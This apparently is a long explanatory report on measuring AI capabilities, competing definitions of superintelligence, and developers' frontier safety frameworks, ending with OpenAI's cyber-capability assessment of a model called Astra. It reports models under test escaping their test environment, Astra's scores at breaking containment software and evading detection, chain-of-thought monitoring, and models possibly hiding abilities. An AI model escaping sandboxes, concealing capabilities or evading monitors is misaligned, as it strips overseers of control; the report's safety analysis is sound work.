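The best evidence that models can do extended work comes from METR's time horizons, a measure proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run a model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

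The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

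A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 27 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, and that its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. Its odds would be four to one (80%) on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99 to one (99%) on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real success rates may fall faster or slower than this as tasks get longer. A hospital that needs 99% reliability could trust such a model only with short tasks, but an intruder who can attack hundreds of hospitals may accept a success rate of 50% or much less.

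METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people were unusually slow, the horizons would be too long. Breaking into a defended network differs from the tests in some of these ways. For example, a careless step may set off an alarm.

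Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a strong objection to using the chart to forecast ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence that the models lack ability, because they can also fail at real work when instructions are unclear or nobody has given them the information they need.

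The mathematical results do not have this weakness, since a program can check a proof. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof concerns a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and Astra helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Very few people could do work of this kind. But developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, which probably explains part of the model's jaggedness.

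### Failures at easier work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, where standards are less clear. It graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

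The models made errors such as reusing existing ideas, sticking with their first attempt and failing to pick out the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, so using one model to check another may be unreliable. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so its scores may not apply to other kinds of work. But the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results shows that a general score can be a poor predictor of performance on a particular job.

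*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. Researchers at Google wrote them, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

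Walsh's claim probably still holds, since even the best models miss some easy questions. They miss few, however, and the larger problem is consistency. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete five steps without a mistake about 86% of the time and fifty steps about 22% of the time.

On Morris and colleagues' scale, the leading models of late 2026 are probably Competent AGI if "most" means a majority and the tasks are those people do at a computer. They are well above the median skilled adult in several fields. Epoch's results are stronger evidence against Expert AGI than against Competent AGI, because its employees are a selected group and a median skilled adult might also fall short of their standard. A stricter assessor could still rate the models Emerging, because Morris and colleagues treat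 learning new skills as a requirement, and Forrester notes that what Astra learned in the ARC games disappeared when the run ended.

"Levels of AGI" also recommends that developers document each model's performance level on different kinds of task. If a model wrote attack code at the 99th percentile but read diagrams at the 20th, this documentation would alert defenders to its skill at writing attack code, which an overall rating of Competent would hide.

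## What would count as superintelligence?

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues equate superintelligence with the top level for general systems, which no system has yet reached. People have argued about such a system since 1965, and in September 2026 the word "superintelligence" entered US politics with two incompatible meanings. The technical meaning grew out of an argument about machines that design machines.

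### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, the statistician who described the "ultraintelligent machine", argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. **(Most in dispute)** Each new machine could design a better one, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
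5. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Step 4 is doubtful because a machine can be better than people at design without its successors improving by much. David Chalmers, who restated the argument in 2010, identified the missing assumption as proportionality, which means that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each redesign instead adds 1.1 times as much as the one before, the tenth adds about 24 points by itself and the total has no limit. Even equal gains would produce an explosion if each took half as long as the one before.

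Researchers may find the easy improvements first, and experiments need chips, electricity and time. If AI did 90% of the work on a new model instantly but the remaining 10% took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster.

Some evidence now suggests that the feedback has begun. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. However, we can't tell from a single doubling whether the next gain will be larger or smaller. The models behind the acceleration are also far from surpassing everyone at everything, so step 1 is a stronger condition than the argument needs, since a system that was good at AI research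 and mediocre at the rest could start the process.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still required superiority in practically every field, and he described three forms that superintelligence could take:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. One of Bostrom's examples is a computer copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes, and a defender who took a day to respond to it would have given it 27 years.
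- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with Earth's technology but a million times its population, and so a vast number of living scientists as able as Einstein.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the difference to the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not prove a theorem however long it had.

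Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. The warning signs might differ, though. Running a system very fast or running many at once takes a lot of computing power, which an outsider may be able to observe, while a better method could raise quality on the same hardware.

All three forms are general, unlike superhuman narrow systems such as Stockfish. A general superintelligence that lacked a skill could study it or build a tool to supply it. Combining narrow systems doesn't produce this generality. If a company put superhuman programs for chess, protein folding and weather forecasting behind one menu, the bundle would beat people at those tasks but have no way to approach a new one.

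Narrow superiority is also much easier to demonstrate. Beating the best players shows that a chess engine is superhuman. No single contest could cover every field in Bostrom's definition, and some fields, such as social skills, are hard to score.

### Would many copies of an expert be enough?

A developer that has trained one expert model can run as many copies as its chips allow. A hundred thousand copies could do far more work than any one person, but Bostrom's collective superintelligence has to outperform any existing cognitive system, including the scientific community and large companies, some of which already employ more than a hundred thousand people.

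The copies would have advantages over employees. They could start work within minutes, and each could read what the others wrote. But they would share blind spots. Suppose eleven reviewers each judge a document correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 92% of the time. If they are copies that fail on the same documents, the vote will be right only 70% of the time. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that copies may also approve each other's mistakes.

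How much it helps to run many copies of an AI depends on the task. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of breaking into any given company. If a thousand copies each attack a different company, they should manage about ten break-ins, and if the attempts are independent, at least one is almost certain to succeed. Here, many moderately good attackers can replace one brilliant attacker. But extra copies don't help with a task that needs an idea none of them would ever have.

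Many copies of an expert model would be a superintelligence only if they worked together better than the best human organisations in most fields. Huang was only guessing when he said that 100,000 agents had no chance of building Nvidia, but he was right to compare them with a human organisation. A security planner should still consider the number of copies, since a group that doesn't meet Bostrom's definition could overwhelm a hospital's defenders.

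### The President's meaning

The term had already appeared in Congress in September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the bill defined artificial superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, which is close to the technical meaning. The bill's text on Congress.wiki mentions nationalisation as a possible way to prevent or manage such a system.

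President Donald Trump used the word differently at the United Nations on September 22, 2026. He complained that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and announced that US documents would use "super" instead, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

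The White House issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on September 29, 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Its opening section praises systems that "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but its definition doesn't require this ability. For now, "Super Intelligence" means "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" as an existing statute defines it. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text.

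That statute is very broad. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that it covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter fits this description, so an agency's security guidance for "SI systems" may apply to ordinary software.

The order also required the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition within 60 days, by November 28, that reflects the abilities praised in the opening section. No proposal appears to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the text to the president and, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, does not say whether anyone will publish it. Only Congress could put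 a new definition into the statute.

On the day of the deadline, Trump posted that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory". *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report on the post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives no new definition. According to Arnold & Porter, the order places no duty on private companies and sets no penalty. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully in federal proposals and filings, because under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

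### The meaning in the bill

On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

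The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable enough to destroy humanity or disempower it, which includes overthrowing the federal government.

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, which would include most versions of AGI. It also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, perhaps just by adding a better harness.

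A separate rule would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the European Union uses to presume systemic risk. The department's head could adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, developers could not train or modify advanced systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

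The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that there are six, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

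An opinion piece in the magazine Reason argues that this list would outlaw today's leading models. The argument is strong because it relies on the sponsors' own press release, which states that current models can hack into computers and automate research. A court might still read the traits more narrowly, since "greatly" has no numerical threshold. Developers would want to know which reading a court would adopt, because some individuals who recklessly broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

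Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Neither version has passed, and both will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has told an interviewer that in the next Congress he wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. That bill would directly target the process in Good's fourth step.

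The two meanings have already caused confusion. Common Dreams quotes Trump telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar replied that experts warn it could kill countless people and that Trump "wants to encourage it". Trump was talking about the whole AI industry, while Casar meant a system that nobody has built. Roll Call also quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was boasting about an industry, but in the technical sense his words describe a race that rival states might try to stop by sabotage.

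### Three systems against the definitions

The table applies each definition to Stockfish, to OpenAI's Astra and to an imaginary system that does better than every expert in every cognitive field. The answers for the two parts of the ban are based on the press release's wording unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Definition | Stockfish | Astra | Better than all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: much smarter than the best people in practically every field | No | No | Yes, if the lead is large |
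| Executive Order 14434: anything the statute calls AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban, earlier summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | No | Probably | Yes |
| Ban: exceeds people across most domains | No | Depends on which people and domains | Yes |
| Ban: able to destroy or disempower humanity | No | No public evidence that it can | Possibly |
| Ban on precursors: has any listed trait | No | Yes, by the sponsors' description | Almost certainly |
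| Pause: at least 10^25 training operations | No | Almost certainly | Probably |

Stockfish counts as "Super Intelligence" under the order because it chooses moves that affect a virtual environment, the chessboard, to pursue an objective people gave it. No other definition in the table includes Stockfish.

Astra is the hardest case for the bill. It probably exceeds people in most domains if the comparison is with an average adult on tasks done at a computer, but not if it is with the best person in each field. "Human cognitive performance" could mean either, so the definition has the same gap as the percentile scales, although those scales do specify their comparison group. The compute marker is easier to apply. If each of the 100,000 chips that trained Astra did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a cautious guess for recent chips, together they would pass 10^25 operations in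 about three days.

The imaginary system could have superior ability without the power to overthrow humanity. If it ran on an isolated computer and could only answer questions about old manuscripts, it might be unable to disempower anyone, but the bill would presumably still ban it for exceeding people across most domains. If it beat the best expert in each field by only 1%, the bill would cover it, but Bostrom's definition probably wouldn't. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold for the lead.

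A narrow system could also fall under the ban. Suppose a model could only design pathogens, but could design one capable of killing most people. It arguably "has sufficient capabilities to destroy" humanity, even though it is no more general than Stockfish. The earlier summary required a system to be able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment, which would probably exclude a design tool that needs people to do the rest. Banning such a tool may well be good policy, but calling it a superintelligence would mean the word had little to do with breadth or general intellect.

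### What a planner could check beforehand

Before training starts, a planner can calculate how much compute it will take. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need 4.5 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the bill's marker. The planner can also check whether the training data includes material on viruses, who will have access to the model, and which tools and permissions the harness will provide. The hardware limits how many copies can run at once. If each copy needs eight chips, a site with 100,000 chips can run at most 12,500 copies.

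Developers can use smaller models to estimate fairly well how accurately a larger one will predict text, but predicting which skills will come with the improvement is much harder. An estimate of text-prediction accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the finished system will exceed people in most domains.

The power to disempower humanity is harder still to check. Nobody can test it by letting a system try, and the answer depends partly on how well governments and companies defend themselves. Testers can examine some of the abilities it would require, such as hacking, deception and obtaining money, but only in a model that already exists. Whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence is also a forecast. For a model that doubles the pace of AI research, that forecast depends on whether the gains grow or shrink, which is the disputed step in Good's argument.

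Some of these questions would remain after training. People can recognise a working cyberattack they could not have produced themselves, but they can't check work like military strategy in the same way. A capable system might also hide what it can do. A ban that applied only to systems that passed capability tests would take effect only once someone had built such a system, which helps explain why the bill adds a compute marker and a list of precursors. Both can apply earlier, but they also cover systems that are not superintelligent.

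A developer can reduce the gap by testing partly trained versions at set intervals and stopping training if a dangerous ability appears. This works only if the testers use a strong harness each time and the developer protects the unfinished model as carefully as the final one, since a thief could continue training it.

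## Which capabilities make developers tighten security?

A developer that plans to stop training when a dangerous ability appears has to decide beforehand which abilities count and what it will do about each one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published such rules. The rules cover individual abilities, mainly in cyberattack, biology and AI research, and don't depend on whether a model is AGI or a superintelligence. A model can reach the threshold for one ability while staying well below it for another.

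### The if-then method

The three companies' rules grew out of the same method, known as if-then commitments. It has four steps:

1. Name a harm. For example, a small group might kill a great many people with a known pathogen.
2. State the ability that would enable it. Here, the model would have to give people with an ordinary science degree the expert help they lack. This statement is the capability threshold.
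3. Test for the ability. The developer might ask the model what went wrong in a series of laboratory experiments and compare its answers with those of virologists.
4. Apply set safeguards if the model has the ability, or if testers cannot show that it lacks it. The developer might block certain answers and guard the model weights more closely.

The second condition in step 4 matters because a model can fail a test and still have the capability being tested. If a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a test system, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly get in. A better harness could raise the rate further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

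Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these rules to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then repairs. Nobody designed them to the standard of a nuclear plant's risk assessment. He argued that research good enough to justify each threshold could take decades, and the risks might arrive sooner. He expected the early rules to be vague and poorly justified, and suggested that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether companies settle the questions the rules leave open. This seems reasonable for a new field, but the freedom to improve rules quickly also lets companies loosen them when they become inconvenient.

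### Three sets of thresholds

Anthropic published its first rules in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The table paraphrases the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
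|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known severe threats. Critical: helps experts create a dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; or replaces the rare experts needed for new ones |
| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. Critical: attacks many well-protected systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | No separate threshold |
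| AI research | High: worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Speeds up AI progress substantially (for example, twofold); or automates any research team at comparable cost | Replaces all the company's researchers; or doubles the rate of AI progress |
| Other | – | Large-scale manipulation; reasoning that could undermine human control | Ability to sabotage, in systems with wide access and heavy use |

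OpenAI requires the safeguards before release for a model at its High level. It also requires them during development for a model at Critical, because such a model could do serious harm from inside the company if a dishonest employee misused it or if it acted on its own.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, so that testing gives it warning before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. For each misuse and AI-research level, the framework recommends a degree of protection for the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

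The developers' lists of harms overlap but differ, which suggests that choosing them is partly a matter of judgment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* includes harmful persuasion among OpenAI's risk areas, but OpenAI dropped it from the framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months later. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, although its usage policy covers misuse that the table leaves out. A model that was exceptional only at hacking could therefore reach OpenAI's highest level without crossing any threshold that Anthropic names.

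### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold moved up to a stricter set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

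Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that the safeguards had worked fairly well. ASL-3 had proved affordable and had led the company to build better filters for dangerous content. The thresholds had worked less well because test results were often inconclusive.

Biology was the main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model can pass a written test and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, so the scores didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

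In a note posted two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that here too, ruling it out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than the company liked.

Anthropic could still follow its old rule despite the ambiguity, because it had applied its safeguards in doubtful cases, as the if-then method recommends. The ambiguity mostly weakened the company's case to everyone else, since a government is unlikely to regulate a whole industry because one developer can't rule out a danger.

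Anthropic's argument about competition bears more directly on the old commitment. The company had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and it now thought that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections they required. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be no safer. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

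The current policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that a given group of people, or the model itself, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This replaces an earlier list of fixed controls. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades in public but does not treat as binding.

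Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only in two cases. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it does. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so these promises will probably rarely apply. It also says that it may pause in other cases.

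### Did Anthropic break its promises?

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments, and that withdrawing them makes it harder to trust any later promise between laboratories, or between a laboratory and a government. He sums up the new position as "no commitments, only statements of intent".

Under the old policy, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold first without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. But thezvi points out that the new policy goes further, because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold. This is the strongest part of his case, since a company that goes first may add much more risk than one that follows a reckless competitor.

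Anthropic had faced a similar complaint earlier. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4 in the promised detail. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, although its policy lacked the warning tests it had once promised to set out.

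In Anthropic's defense, the company had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change before any model made it necessary. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, argued for the new version and thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Some critics agree that Anthropic was right to abandon them. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, considers the old policy so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it, but he thinks the company should still answer for breaking its promises.

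Both charges can be true, because a promise can be unwise to keep and still mislead the people who believed it. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has left itself room, and its 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Planners outside these companies should probably treat the frameworks as good evidence of what the companies test, but weak evidence that they would stop.

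### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The revised policy soon faced a test over AI models' ability to do AI research. Anthropic worries about this ability because fast progress in AI could bring all the other dangerous abilities before anyone is prepared for them. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

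The second way requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise predict and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial share of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A developer progressing at double the rate would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Making researchers twice as productive might increase the rate of progress by much less, because experiments also need chips and time.

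Anthropic's August risk report placed the company below this threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products, which made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe the pace had doubled. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because the models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

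METR's researchers were by then working inside Anthropic, with access to data on unreleased models. They based their estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled partly on benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had recently estimated 1.7, but without including its newest internal models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that number very uncertain.

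In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model gave a higher estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company.

METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too high. The benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

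In a separate review, also in November, METR found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR (2026) had earlier found that the argument in the February risk report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said that the abilities it had observed in current models were not the reason. The word "expect" in the policy allowed it to rely on a forecast. Doing so is sensible for a danger that could grow quickly, because a developer that waited to observe a doubling might have little time left to respond. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold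 had probably been crossed.

An outside expert must review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold, but Anthropic does not have to stop training. A finding based on future models leaves some doubt about which existing models count. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by the models themselves. Its stricter recommendations for the industry call for protection against theft by the strongest plausible attackers, including top-tier states not bound by any credible safety regime, and for controls that even the chief executive could not bypass.

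### GPT-6 Astra: the warning

OpenAI's Astra shows the if-then method in operation from the first warning to the release. The threshold in question was the Critical level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
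- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, when a person has given it only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. That model could find flaws and build pieces of an attack, but in testing it could not complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It had run the tests over the preceding few days and reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the controls the company then applied:

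- Testers worked with the model in isolated environments.
- OpenAI restricted its access to networks and tools.
- The company strengthened the protection of the weights, including by encryption.
- Monitors read the model's written reasoning during all agentic work, training and testing included, and alerted staff who could interrupt it.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. It recommended security controls to the outside testers because they would otherwise have been a weak point.

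After OpenAI models under test got out of their test environment in July, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

So OpenAI began the precautions more than three weeks before it determined what Astra could do. If it had waited for a firm finding, people would have spent those weeks working with a possibly Critical model under the old controls.

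### GPT-6 Astra: the finding

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tests. The security company Irregular ran the last three.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (best of four tries) | Work out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
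| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (average success) | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra got much better at finding and exploiting security flaws but barely improved at avoiding detection. If that result holds outside the laboratory, good intrusion detection is still worth having against an intruder who uses Astra.

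Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. This is the least informative of its scores because the flaws were public, so Astra may have learned about them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

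OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real, widely used software. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas, and Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and withheld the products' names.

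Irregular's results were less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Irregular judged the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The results may differ from OpenAI's because the testers used "hardened" differently, or because Astra had more time and more assistants in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's published details also cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. An outsider could reasonably call the finding uncertain, but this makes little practical difference under the if-then method, because the safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out the ability.

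### One model, three ratings

OpenAI rated the same model, Astra, lower in the other two areas. It reached High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. Four tests of practical laboratory knowledge informed that rating.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
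| Practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The third row shows that the way doubt is treated can change the result. Astra refused many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to. It falls below the threshold if those refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes, which is the cautious choice because someone who got around the training might obtain the answers. OpenAI also thinks that two of the four tests may have become too easy to be useful.

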